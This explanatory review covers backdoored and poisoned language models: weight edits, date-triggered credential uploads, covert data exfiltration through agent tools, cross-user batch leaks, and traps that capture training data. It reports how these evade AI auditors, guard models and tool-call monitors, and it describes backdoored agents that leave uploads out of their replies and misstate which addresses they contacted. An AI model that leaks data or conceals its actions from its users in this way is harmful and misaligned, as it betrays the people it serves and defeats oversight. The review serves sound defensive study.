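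The written reasoning is a better place to look for Kerkoporta. The Qwen3.5 models generate reasoning before they act, and in the poisoned versions it referred to the trigger and the payload. When the researchers trained versions whose reasoning left these out, the attack success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one. A person or program that read the reasoning before the harness ran each call would therefore have had a good chance of stopping the attack. Someone who read only the agent's final answer might miss it, since the answer can describe the completed task and leave out the payload.

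Syros and colleagues expect that other attackers could learn to keep the reasoning clean, so this sign may not last. In Lazarus, the edited neurons force the model to output the payload directly, without any reasoning about the trigger.

### Finding the edit in the weights

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether someone with only the suspect checkpoint could tell that it had been altered. They prepared 114 edited checkpoints and collected 103 clean ones. First they gave each checkpoint to two AI auditors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had up to two hours to inspect its weights and run it. Then they used what the auditors had looked for, and their own knowledge of the attack, to build a statistical detector that searches for neurons with unusual weights.

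| Method | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% of 114 | 1.0% of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% of 114 | 1.9% of 103 |
| Statistical detector | 91.4% of 35 | 9.7% of 31 |

The two AI auditors failed in different ways. Astra reached no decision on any of the other clean checkpoints, so it could flag a model but couldn't clear one for use. Opus 5.5 did reach decisions, but it declared 47 of the edited checkpoints clean.

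In a small test, the detector found more of the edits, catching 32 of 35 edited checkpoints. It also wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, and with so few clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. All 114 edited checkpoints came from six combinations of base model and trigger type, and the researchers assigned each one separately to training or testing. The detector had therefore probably seen close relatives of most of the backdoors it was tested on. It might do worse on a new base model or against an attacker who edited the weights in another way.

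Even at the reported rates, a public model site would struggle to use the detector alone. If one model in every thousand contained a Lazarus edit, the detector would flag about 106 clean models for each edited one it caught. It could still be useful as a first filter if someone had time to examine every flagged model. A company that installs two or three models a year could more easily investigate the false alarms.

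Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the threat as one that AI agents can detect. Papailiopoulos, quoted by Pogorelec, is more cautious and says that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified originals. Lazarus should stand out in such a comparison because it changes a few neurons a lot, while legitimate fine-tuning spreads its changes across the model. However, the defender needs an original they can trust, and they would not have one if an insider altered the weights before the company made its first protected copy.

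Comparing weights would reveal much less about Kerkoporta. The publisher says openly that the model is a fine-tune, so a customer who compared it with the original would expect widespread changes and find them. Zeng and colleagues tested the detector only on Lazarus edits, so their tests give no evidence that it would help with Kerkoporta. Checking that nobody changed the file after publication would not help either, because the publisher is the attacker.

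### From a tool call to stolen credentials

Suppose a developer asks an agent running on a tampered model to list the unfinished tasks in a project. The agent reads a file that contains the trigger. The model then writes two tool calls, one that searches the project as requested and one for the attacker. Both are in the correct format, so the harness runs both.

The attacker's call downloads a program and runs it under the developer's account. The program can read whatever the account can, which often includes keys for cloud services and access tokens for code repositories. It sends these to the attacker while the agent returns a correct list of unfinished tasks. The attacker can then sign in to those services as the developer from another computer.

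The number of edited neurons limits only the length of the command the model can write, and a short command can fetch a program of any size. The account that runs the program determines what the program can do. Zeng and colleagues compare a triggered agent that has a command line, network access and credentials to a remote login as the user. They say two popular agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, provide all three by default.

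The same seven neurons would have almost no effect in a model that can only chat. In the web server demonstration, the script ran with full administrator rights, but only inside a test container, where it printed a banner. Even a much larger change to the weights would not have given the script access to anything outside the container.

This limit depends on what the agent's tools can reach, not just on which tools the harness lists. An agent may need only to read and edit one project, but the computer it runs on may store a key that controls the company's entire cloud account. If the agent's command line can reach that key, the attacker can escalate their privileges to everything the key allows.

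The right restriction also depends on the payload. Blocking connections to unknown addresses would stop the download in this example and Kerkoporta's reporting of later commands, but not the deletion of files, which needs no network. A recent backup of the project that the agent can't reach would make the deletion only an inconvenience. Kerkoporta's remaining payload waits for the attacker to connect, so a firewall that refuses incoming connections should stop it. A sandbox with no real credentials, no network access and only a copy of the project would contain all three payloads. Requiring human approval of each command might also stop them, but Syros and colleagues didn't include human intervention in their experiments, so their results don't show how often a person would notice.

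## Private data sent out through an agent's tools

Command-line access makes theft easy because the attacker's program can collect a user's keys and send them off. Many office agents have no command line, but they can look up private records and search the web, and a poisoned model can leak data with those two tools alone.

### Three conditions

This kind of data exfiltration has three requirements. The agent must have access to private data and an outbound channel, meaning a way to send information somewhere the attacker can read. Something must also make the model send the data through that channel. Matsuoka's five conditions describe these requirements in more detail.

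*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a similar list for prompt injection. Willison's third item is exposure to untrusted content, since a web page or an email can contain the instruction that makes the model leak the data. A poisoned model needs no such instruction, so an agent could leak a company's documents even if it read nothing else.

### How a web search carries data out

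OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that when an agent opens a web page, it sends the page's full address to the site, which commonly logs it. An address can include extra text, which is how many sites receive a search term. If the agent puts a customer's phone number there, the site's owner can read it in the log, even if the page loads normally and gives the agent a useful answer. Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request can leak data this way, including one that only loads images.

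Some search tools send every query to one search company, so an attacker who can't see that company's records learns nothing. Others also open pages at addresses the model chooses, which gives an attacker a way to receive data. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) demonstrates this with an unpoisoned model that could search both the web and a company's internal documents. During a routine search, the agent read a malicious page whose hidden instructions made it use its search tool both to look up company data and to send the data to the attacker's server.

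Asking the user for permission gives limited protection. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) points out that users usually approve a tool such as "web search" as a whole and never see the individual requests. Many interfaces also shorten long addresses, which can hide the part that contains the data.

### An agent that leaks its user's profile

Zhang and Pei built a backdoor called Back-Reveal to test this kind of leak. In their setup, an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it as a specialist assistant and runs a server that poses as a search service. The victim downloads the model and connects it to two common tools, one that stores details about the user and one that makes web requests. When the conversation turns to a chosen subject, the model looks up the stored details and sends them to the attacker's server, then answers the user's question.

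The researchers tried three topics, each aimed at a different group: live streamers, people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. The trigger was one to five ordinary words from the topic, anywhere in the user's question. An attack counted as successful if the model called the memory tool and then made a request to the attacker's server. All the calls ran in a sandbox with invented users.

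The table gives the attack success rates across the three subjects and the false trigger rates on unrelated questions.

| Model | Success, one-word trigger | Success, three-word trigger | False triggers, one word | False triggers, three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3–94.7% | 96.7–97.0% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12 billion weights) | 95.2–95.5% | 97.3–97.6% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
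| gpt-oss-20b | 96.2–96.6% | 97.9–98.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Each success rate comes from 1,000 triggered questions and each false trigger rate from 5,000 general ones. The general questions came from a public collection on many topics, so the test doesn't measure how often the backdoor misfires on questions about the chosen subject that lack the trigger words. An attacker who wants data from everyone interested in that subject might not mind those misfires.

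With most backdoors, even a false trigger rate of 0.2% would soon make someone in a busy office suspicious. With this one, the user still gets a sensible answer, so only someone reading a record of outgoing requests would see the misfires. The models' scores on a standard conversation test also fell by less than 1%, which no user would notice.

### Leaks over a longer conversation

The attacker's server can also reply. The agent treats the reply as a search result, which can lead it to ask the user for more details. In one example, with invented details, a carer asks about a medicine and care homes. A second message gives the family's city and the mother's insurance, and a third gives the carer's working hours and email address. The agent sends all of these to the attacker.

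Zhang and Pei estimated, but did not measure, how much such conversations would leak. They assumed a profile of ten details, with at most two new ones leaking per successful turn. If the user always cooperates, they estimate that about 7.8 details would leak after five turns, which they call an upper bound. The estimate falls to 5.2 details if there is a 75% chance at each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger stays in the conversation, to 2.6 if the chance is 50%, and to 0.8 if it is 25%.

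These estimates don't match the formula in the paper:

expected details leaked = 2 × (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵)

Here p, the chance that a turn succeeds, is *c* multiplied by the attack success rate (97%) and by the chance that the server's reply reaches the model (81% to 89% in the paper). The formula assumes that one failed turn ends the attack. Even with an 89% delivery rate, it gives about 6.5 details for a fully cooperative user, and about 3.2, 1.5 and 0.5 for the other three cases. The published estimates are therefore probably too high, but the conclusion that uncooperative users quickly cut off the leak still holds.

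The first leak doesn't depend on the user's cooperation, because the agent sends what is already in its memory. The calculation assumes that only two details are stored there at the start. An assistant used for a year might have far more, and a single triggered question could then reveal more than the calculation estimates for five turns.

### Replies that leave out the upload

Two sets of experiments suggest that an agent's own account of its work gives users very little help in detecting a leak.

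*Sleeper Cell*, a preprint by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (March 2026), describes a backdoored version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B that is triggered by a date. Once the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year, the model adds a tool call to whatever command-line task the user requested. That call uploads the machine's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys. The attacker has to train the model and persuade people to download it, but can then wait for the date.

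The model made the upload in 99.6% of triggered trials and 0.7% of clean ones, averaged over a range of settings. Fewer than 0.3% of its replies mentioned the upload. These figures come from a test set of only about 100 requests, so the true rates of the rarer events could easily be higher or lower.

In September, the same team repeated the work on a larger scale in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026). They used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and 1,000 requests of each kind. The attack success rate was at least 99.6% and the false trigger rate was at most 0.6%. In the main test, no reply mentioned the upload. About 96% of the time, the model made the upload alongside the tool call the user wanted, so the user's task still got done.

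The March preprint presented a round of reinforcement learning as the way to make the model conceal the upload. The September paper found that reinforcement learning was unnecessary, because the replies in the training data didn't mention the upload and the model learned to write similar ones. Unpoisoned models shown the same upload in their own history mentioned it in more than 90% of replies, so the training caused the omission.

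An altered computational graph can have a similar effect without any training. *Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated this with a version of Microsoft's Phi-4. When the agent requested a web page, the request went through an outside server, which forwarded it to the right site and returned the page. The user got the expected content, and the reply named only the original site. The server could record every address the agent requested, any passwords or access tokens in the request, and everything that came back.

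In a second demonstration, the outside server added a hidden instruction to the page. When the user asked the agent which address it had really contacted, the agent gave the wrong answer. Asking an agent what it did therefore can't replace reading its tool calls.

Divyanshu shows that the attack is possible but gives no attack success rate or false trigger rate, so its reliability is unclear. The trigger is something the agent does all the time, which gives the attacker a lot of data but makes the backdoor easy to find by asking the agent to open one page and checking where the request went. HiddenLayer recommends inspecting a model's graph before using it, and sells a scanner that it says detects this attack. The company reports no tests of how often the scanner misses altered graphs or wrongly flags clean ones.

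### Three checks that caught the date trigger

The March preprint only suggested defences. In September, Pallakonda and colleagues tested four, and three of them worked.

The most practical defense is a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. A small, fast classifier looks at the call alone and rates how dangerous it seems. If the rating is high, a larger language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. In a test on about 10,000 calls, the monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. The classifier alone also caught every upload but wrongly flagged 16% of legitimate calls. For an agent that makes 500 legitimate calls a day, adding the second model would cut daily false alarms from about 82 to about 9.

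The monitor needs no access to the model, and its classifier was not trained on the upload command. However, all the malicious calls in the test were the same command in different conversations. Catching all of them shows that the monitor is consistent, but is little evidence of how it would do against other payloads. Back-Reveal's requests, for example, look like searches, so they are less obviously dangerous than a command that uploads passwords.

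The second check is to run the model on ordinary requests with its temperature turned up. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, so a high setting makes unlikely behaviour more common. At the highest setting tested, the poisoned models made the upload in 2% to 4% of clean trials. A model trained on the same conversations without the poison never did so in 12,000 trials. A tester could therefore expect at least 20 uploads in 1,000 such requests without knowing the trigger. The tester would still have to recognise the upload, which the researchers did by searching for a command they already knew.

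The third check compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model. All fine-tuning moves the weights, so the tester also trains a clean model in the same way for comparison. By the researchers' measure, the poisoned models' weights had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean model's at the smaller size and 1.5 times as far at the larger. The tester needs to know how the suspect model was trained, which an attacker has no reason to describe honestly. The check suits a large model site or a safety team, but probably not an ordinary customer.

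The fourth idea was to look for lower scores on tests of truthfulness and other safety-related behaviour. The March preprint had suggested this because its poisoned model scored 0.57 on a truthfulness test, compared with 0.81 for the original model. In September, however, a poisoned model scored within 0.3 percentage points of a clean model with the same kind of fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had caused the drop rather than the poison.

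### Poisoned recordings of agents at work

A company can also plant this kind of backdoor in its own agent by accident. Developers often train a small, cheap agent on traces, which are recordings of what a stronger "teacher" agent saw and did. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied several ways to corrupt this process. An attacker can supply poisoned traces directly or, without access to the training data, hide instructions on a website or in a tool that the teacher uses. In the second case, the teacher obeys the instructions and leaks some data, the developer's software records the leak as part of the job, and the small agent learns to do the same.

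The researchers tested the second route on two simulated jobs: customer service for an online shop and general website use. The payload sent the customer's details or the user's goal to an outside server.

| Job | Poisoned share of traces | Leak rate before training | Leak rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 5% (200 traces) | 17% | 100% |
| Using websites | 2.3% (1,242 traces) | 41% | 91.7% |

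The trigger in this experiment was the same hidden instruction that had worked on the teacher, so agents sometimes leaked data even before training. The poison made this existing weakness much worse, but it is hard to say by how much because the agents were also far less capable before training. The web agent had completed only 0.6% of its tasks, and an agent that can barely use a website may also be bad at following an attacker's instructions there. An agent trained on clean traces would have been a fairer comparison.

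The experiments with directly supplied traces don't have this problem, because their trigger was harmless-looking text with no instruction in it. In customer service, 100 poisoned traces out of about 4,000 produced a leak rate of 97%. With 80 the rate was 1%, and with 40 it was zero. Pallakonda and colleagues also found a threshold, but a much higher one. Across 161 training runs, their backdoor never became reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however many clean ones there were. The experiments used different models, triggers and payloads, so neither number is a safe limit for a developer. Both teams found that the attack's success rate jumps suddenly as poisoned examples are added, so a small test with little poison could be falsely reassuring.

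Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the traces poisoned, the leak rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion weights and almost 100% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Later training didn't help much. Boisvert and colleagues gave a poisoned customer-service agent three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean tasks, which raised its task success from 35% to 45% but left the leak rate above 99%. The training rewarded the agent for finishing the task, which it can do even if it leaks data. A backdoored base model also kept leaking in more than 90% of triggered customer-service tasks after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. However, half of that model's earlier training data was poisoned, so a more lightly poisoned model might be easier to repair.

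Software that screens training data for harmful content mostly failed to detect the poisoned traces. The best of four guard models caught 69% of the poisoned web traces without flagging any clean ones, but the other three caught less than 7%. On the customer-service data, the best guard caught 21% of the poisoned traces but also flagged half of the clean ones. Two guards that monitored the trained agent as it ran did little better. One cut the leak rate on websites from 92% to 85%, and neither prevented any leaks in customer service.

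This seems to conflict with the monitor's perfect detection rate in *SilentCall*. The most likely reason is that the payloads differ. A customer-service agent routinely handles names and addresses, so a call containing them looks normal unless the guard checks where they are being sent and whether the customer asked for that. A monitor that reads the whole conversation might do better, but neither team tested one on this payload.

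### Removing one condition at a time

If all three conditions are necessary, removing any one of them should stop the leak. The table applies this test to each attack. The 0%, 17% and 41% figures are measurements, and the other entries are inferences from how the attacks work.

| Attack | No private data | No outbound channel | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-Reveal | The stored profile is safe, but a modified payload could send the current conversation | Nothing leaves | No backdoor, though prompt injection could still cause a leak |
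| *SilentCall* | The upload contains nothing useful | The upload fails | 0% of 1,000 triggered requests |
| *Malice in Agentland* | Impractical, since the agent needs customers' details | Nothing leaves | 17% or 41% if the agent reads the hidden instruction |
| *Agentic ShadowLogic* | The server sees only requests for public pages | The web tool stops working, which may expose the backdoor | Requests go straight to the right site |

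Closing the outbound channel stops the leak in all four cases, and according to Willison, this is how companies have usually fixed leaks caused by prompt injection. But Boisvert and colleagues note that an attacker who can't send data out could instead train the agent to delete records or change someone's permissions. An approved email account is also an outbound channel, so the agent could still leak data through it if it stays open.

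Replacing a poisoned model removes the backdoor, but a stranger's text can still get an unpoisoned model to leak data, as the rates of 17% and 41% show. A company that changes only the model still faces the ordinary risk of prompt injection, which may be considerable.

Developers can often remove an agent's access to some private data. An agent that answers one customer at a time needs only that customer's record, and a coding agent can usually work without the passwords in its environment. An attacker would then get only the data that the current task requires.

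Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar test into a design rule. Until developers can reliably stop prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can communicate externally or change things. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can access and change a company's live systems but reads only trusted material. This design is a reasonable defence against prompt injection but not against a poisoned model, because a date or the company's own files can act as the trigger. The other two arrangements, which restrict the agent's access to data or its ability to act, would still help. Meta says the rule doesn't protect agents against every kind of threat.

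### Agents that meet the conditions by default

No vendor deliberately ships a poisoned model, so in practice a product's default settings determine the first two conditions. An agent that meets both will leak data once someone gives it a poisoned model.

Agents that people run on their own machines with downloaded models are the most exposed. Zhang and Pei say that these set-ups commonly combine a memory with unrestricted web access, and they give examples built with popular toolkits. A downloaded model has neither tool by itself, so the user often adds both. Other products, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, come with both already included.

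Coding agents also tend to meet both conditions, because they need to read a project and often look things up online. *Takedown* (2025), a study of security flaws in coding agents, found an agent whose built-in tool for fetching web pages didn't ask for the user's approval. By default, that agent's input also included information about the workspace and the contents of any open files, so a single unapproved request could send that data off the machine.

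Services that a company hosts itself are usually less exposed, because customers can't swap in a stranger's model and an attacker would have to poison the company's own. Some of these services also restrict outgoing requests. OpenAI checks whether a web request would send something from the conversation to a third party, and if so, it blocks the request or asks the user first. It also offers a stricter Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing requests. In June, Willison (2026) noted that this mode was becoming available on personal accounts, including free ones. OpenAI designed both measures for prompt injection, but they should also hinder a poisoned model, as long as the software enforcing them runs outside the model.

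## Leaks without tools: other users' requests and private training data

Any poisoned model that outsiders can use may leak data in its answers, even if it has no tools. Closing an agent's outbound channels doesn't prevent this if the attacker is allowed to read the answers.

The simplest target is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company writes for its chatbot and usually wants to keep private. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that recites its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. The attacker has to plant the backdoor before the company adopts the model, and can then collect the prompt as an ordinary user. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time, and the model did the new task almost exactly as well as a clean one.

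A company can limit this harm by keeping passwords and customer details out of the system prompt. It has less control over what its users type, and it may need private examples to train the model. Researchers have shown that a poisoned model can leak both.

### Many users in one batch

Graphics processors work most efficiently on many requests at once. In batched inference, a server therefore collects requests from several users into a batch, runs the model on all of them together and sends each user their own result. The batch is like a table with one row per user, and in most models the calculations on one row don't affect the others.

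Users rely on this separation, which *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a fundamental but often implicit assumption. The paper gives examples of it failing without a poisoned model. In 2023, a caching bug in ChatGPT showed some people the chat histories of other active users, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. The researchers also used a known security flaw to break into a popular serving program and change how it assigned stored data to requests. When two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the model greeted both as Alice.

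*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov et al., 2025) showed that an altered model can break the separation between users' requests in a batch even when the server software works correctly. Küchler and colleagues changed the model's computational graph so that a trigger phrase in one user's request affects another user's row in the batch. The attacker needs to alter the model before the server loads it and have an ordinary account on that server. An insider could do this, but the researchers think the main risk comes from people who convert models to other formats or republish fine-tuned versions.

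Adding 19 operations to the graph of Google's Gemma 2B, which has more than 4,000, was enough for two of the three attacks the researchers describe.

### Reading, replacing and steering

With those 19 operations, an attacker can read another user's answer or replace it with text of their own. Both attacks are guaranteed to work once triggered, because the graph copies data from one row to another. Küchler and colleagues therefore ran no trials of them, and the 100% success rate follows from the design. They also give no false trigger rate.

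Reading gives the attacker the victim's answer but not the question. To get the question, the attacker can use steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes the victim's answer. For example, steering may make the model start its answer by repeating the question, so an attacker who also read the answer would have both.

Steering is probabilistic. The table shows how often it worked on three small models, depending on where in the model the researchers applied it. The figures in brackets are for the unaltered models.

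| Effect on the victim's answer | Gemma 2B | Qwen2-VL 2B | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the victim's question | 7–88% (8%) | 83–100% (6%) | 86–99% (5%) |
| Refuses to help | 9–100% (0%) | 40–100% (29%) | 25–100% (11%) |
| Threatens to report the victim | 3–99% (2%) | 85–100% (0%) | 34–100% (0%) |

An attacker can try different places and keep the best, so the upper figures are more realistic. They may still be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best places using the same results. The test for refusals was also crude, because it counted any answer containing the word "sorry", which the unaltered Qwen model used 29% of the time.

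Replacing a victim's answer could do more damage than reading it. Küchler and colleagues mention phishing, since a victim has little reason to distrust a link in their own chat session. If the victim were using an agent, the replacement could presumably be a tool call, which the victim's harness would run with the victim's permissions, though the researchers didn't test this.

The attacker can't easily choose a victim, because the server decides which requests share a batch. Suppose a server is handling 1,000 requests and assigns them to batches at random, and the backdoor reads one other row in its batch. Each triggered request then has about a 0.1% chance of returning a particular person's answer, but it will almost always return someone's. The attack is therefore better suited to collecting whatever a company's customers are discussing than to spying on one executive.

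### Why this is privilege escalation

Most attacks on agents misuse permissions that the agent already has. Here the attacker has a valid account that lets them see only their own answers. The server checks everyone's identity correctly and sends each row to its owner, but the model has already copied another user's answer into the attacker's row. This gives the attacker access that their account doesn't allow, which is privilege escalation between users.

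Least privilege doesn't help much, because the server has to handle every user's requests to answer them. It could stop putting different customers' requests in the same batch, but that would use the hardware less efficiently.

### Proving that requests stay separate

Testing a model with sample requests is unlikely to reveal this backdoor, since the tester would have to guess the trigger. Küchler and colleagues instead wrote a program that checks the graph without running the model on real requests. It tries to prove that no user's input can influence another user's output.

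The program gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation. If an operation combines values from two users, the result carries both labels. Each user's output should carry only that user's label.

Recording every label on every value would take too much memory, so the program keeps only the lowest and the highest. A value that depends only on user 3 has the pair (3, 3), and one that depends only on user 7 has (7, 7). When an operation combines two values, the new pair is:

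(lowest, highest) = (min(a₁, b₁), max(a₂, b₂))

Here (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) are the label pairs of the two values being combined. Combining users 3 and 7 gives (3, 7), and the two numbers differ only if more than one user is involved. Later operations can't hide the mixture, because the lowest label can never rise and the highest can never fall. The model's own weights carry a neutral label that leaves the others unchanged.

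This is a much stronger defence than a detector that looks for suspicious patterns, because it works for any trigger and also catches accidental leaks. The proof took less than 30 minutes for even the most complex models tested. However, each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so a company must check every variant it runs. The program also supports only one file format and can't handle models whose internal sizes depend on the data. It assumes that the server and the software that compiles the model can be trusted, and it doesn't cover leaks through indirect clues such as response times.

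A proof of separation does not cover what the model does to a single user. A model with a backdoor that removes refusals would still pass, as would one with a graph change that redirects a user's own tool calls.

Shi and colleagues enforce the separation while the model is running. Their system encrypts each user's data with a separate key whenever it is outside the graphics processor, tracks who owns each part of the processor's memory, and rejects operations that mix owners. In their tests, this reduced the server's throughput by up to about 4%, or up to 10.7% with extra hardware protection against a dishonest host. They designed it to protect against hacked or faulty serving software and didn't test it on a poisoned graph, but it should block this attack because copying between rows mixes owners.

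### Accidental leaks in published models

Küchler and colleagues ran their checker on 1,680 model files from 519 repositories on Hugging Face. It proved that 361 files kept users separate and found that 269 did not. It reached neither result for the other 1,050, which could happen for several reasons, such as the checker having no rule for one of a file's operations.

The 269 leaks were unintended and came from dynamic quantization, a common way to make models faster. Quantization rounds the numbers inside a model to a small set of values, often 256 of them. The dynamic version chooses the spacing between those values while the model runs:

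spacing = (largest number − smallest number) / 255

In the leaking models, the spacing depends on the largest and smallest numbers in the whole batch. If the numbers range from −1 to 1, the spacing is about 0.008. If one user's request produces numbers from −3 to 5, the spacing becomes about 0.031 for everyone, and the other users' results change slightly. Those changes contain a little information about the request that caused them.

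*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an attacker could learn from such changes. The attacker guesses at the victim's text, works out what output the model would have given the attacker alongside each guess, and compares that with the output they actually received. This recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens in passages of up to 20 tokens. But the models were very small, with at most 135 million weights, and the batch contained only the attacker and the victim. The attacker also had to know which model the server used and see the exact probability of its most likely token.

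Those accuracy figures leave out every run that took more than four hours. With the two general-purpose models, 96 and 88 of 100 runs finished in time. With a model trained only on children's stories, 8 to 12 of 100 finished when the victim's text was about something else. Even with the general-purpose models, the attack needed around 1,000 guesses per token.

A real service would be harder to attack. The method depends on detecting differences of about one part in a million, and when the researchers sent a commercial service the same prompt 20 times, the probabilities varied noticeably. The 269 models have a flaw, but nobody has shown that an attacker could use it to read a stranger's requests on a working service. The fix is to calculate the spacing separately for each token, which many serving programs already do.

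Researchers had found a similar accidental leak in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised components with limited room. One user's tokens can take up room that another's would have used. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) exploited this to recover 996 of 1,000 common English words, letter by letter. The experiment used only the first two layers of a model, switched it to a vulnerable way of assigning tokens, and let the attacker arrange the batch. The attack took about 100 queries per letter, whereas the deliberate backdoor can return a complete answer in response to a single request.

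### Training examples trapped in the weights

Private training data can stay in a model's weights for as long as anyone keeps the model, whereas another user's request is in a batch only while the server is answering it. Companies often fine-tune downloaded models on customer conversations, medical questions or internal documents, and may assume the data is safe because it never leaves their own computers.

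Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that this assumption can fail if someone tampered with the downloaded model's weights. They built "data traps", small parts of a model that react to very few inputs. When a training example activates a trap, the resulting update writes the example into the trap's weights. The same update shuts the trap so that later training doesn't overwrite the stored example.

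A trap may stay open if the model happens to classify the example correctly. In the simplest version, a model with *k* well-adjusted traps that sorts inputs into *C* categories should capture this many examples:

expected examples = k × (1 − 1/C)

With 40 traps and 50 categories, that is about 39. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from BERT, a text model, and ViT, an image model. They recovered some of the questions used to train BERT almost word for word.

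The attacker alters the model once, before the victim downloads it, but must later read the fine-tuned weights to collect the examples. Feng and Tramèr could recover whole examples through queries alone, but only from simple models. The traps also lowered the larger models' accuracy, and a trap that failed to shut could ruin the fine-tuning. The published results come from runs where this didn't happen. A few dozen examples are a small part of most datasets, but leaking that many medical records would be a serious breach.

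An attacker who can only query a model can still find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset has the same disease. In another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen and colleagues (2024) poisoned both text and image models to make such tests much more precise. They recommend that publishers release fingerprints of their files to expose altered copies, much as Schulz and colleagues do for computational graphs.

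Feng and Tramèr assumed that the victim retrains all the weights. Many companies use LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. *MineGrad* (2026) reports recovering fine-tuning data from LoRA training too, when the attacker has tampered with both the model and the LoRA components. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a similar backdoor for federated training, in which several organisations train a shared model and exchange updates instead of data. The backdoor still works if the victims use LoRA on most of the model, but not if they use LoRA on the part that stores the data.

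### A publisher who asks for the data back

A chatbot's users can't usually read its weights, so *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a model publisher who can only send messages to the customer's finished model. Before release, the publisher trains the model to respond to a trigger by repeating questions from its training data. After the customer fine-tunes the model on private questions and answers, the trigger makes it repeat those questions instead.

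The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of 5,000 training examples. In the best realistic case, the publisher recovered 76.3% of the customer's questions word for word. This rose to 94.9% when the publisher knew every word that began a question. Some leakage happens without a backdoor. In one test, a clean 7-billion-parameter model leaked 9.1% of its questions, compared with 39.6% for the backdoored version. Larger models leaked more. The backdoor didn't lower scores on general tests.

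The publisher recovers only the questions, but these can contain personal details, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a strong model could write new answers to them. The recovered text also includes many invented or half-correct questions, which the publisher can't reliably separate from the real ones. Collecting it can take 100,000 requests even in the smallest of the main experiments, so a customer who limits or monitors heavy users might notice.

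The attack depends on the customer training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which makes the model memorise the questions. Some popular fine-tuning software does this. Training only on the answers should remove most of the problem, and should do little harm to a chatbot that never needs to write its users' questions.

Other defences did worse. Asking a model directly to repeat its training questions exposed one version of the backdoor but not another. Longer training sometimes increased the leak.

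Differential privacy reduced the leakage but made the model much less useful. It adds noise during training to limit how much any one example can affect the result. Its strength depends on a number called ε (epsilon), and one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most roughly e^ε. For ε = 8 that factor is almost 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee. Developers accept such settings because ordinary attacks extract far less than the limit allows. Feng and Tramèr found that a backdoored model can leak nearly the maximum, so a company that doesn't trust the model needs a much smaller ε.

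### Model code that looks for secrets

Passwords and access keys are harder to steal than ordinary questions because they look random and may appear only once in the data. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried the earlier question-stealing method on such secrets and recovered none. They succeeded by tampering with the program code that comes with a model.

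Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face need their own code to run. In their attack, this code activates when the victim fine-tunes the model. It searches the training data for anything that looks like a secret, such as a key or phone number, and makes the model memorise what it finds. Unlike malware that acts as soon as someone loads a model, the code needs no internet connection. The attacker later retrieves the secrets by querying the deployed model, and each secret comes with a check code that shows whether the model has memorised it correctly.

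The table shows results for a model with 3 billion weights when secrets made up about 0.37% of the training text. A secret counted only if it and its check code were both exactly right.

| Training task | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 98.4% |
| Answering medical questions | 100% |
| Summarising emails | 99.1% |

Recovery fell sharply when the data contained more secrets. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text, 67% of them were recovered from the same model and 85% from a model with 8 billion weights. The researchers had added these artificial secrets to public datasets. In a separate test on real emails, the code found 98.9% of the sensitive details, though about 16% of what it flagged was not sensitive.

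The victim would see few signs of trouble. The model performed at most 3% worse on its normal work, and training took 13.8% longer. Four code scanners raised no alerts, and two AI models asked to audit the code failed to detect the theft in 30 attempts between them. A guard model that checked the answers blocked 77% of secrets sent as plain text, but only 6% of those the attacker had disguised.

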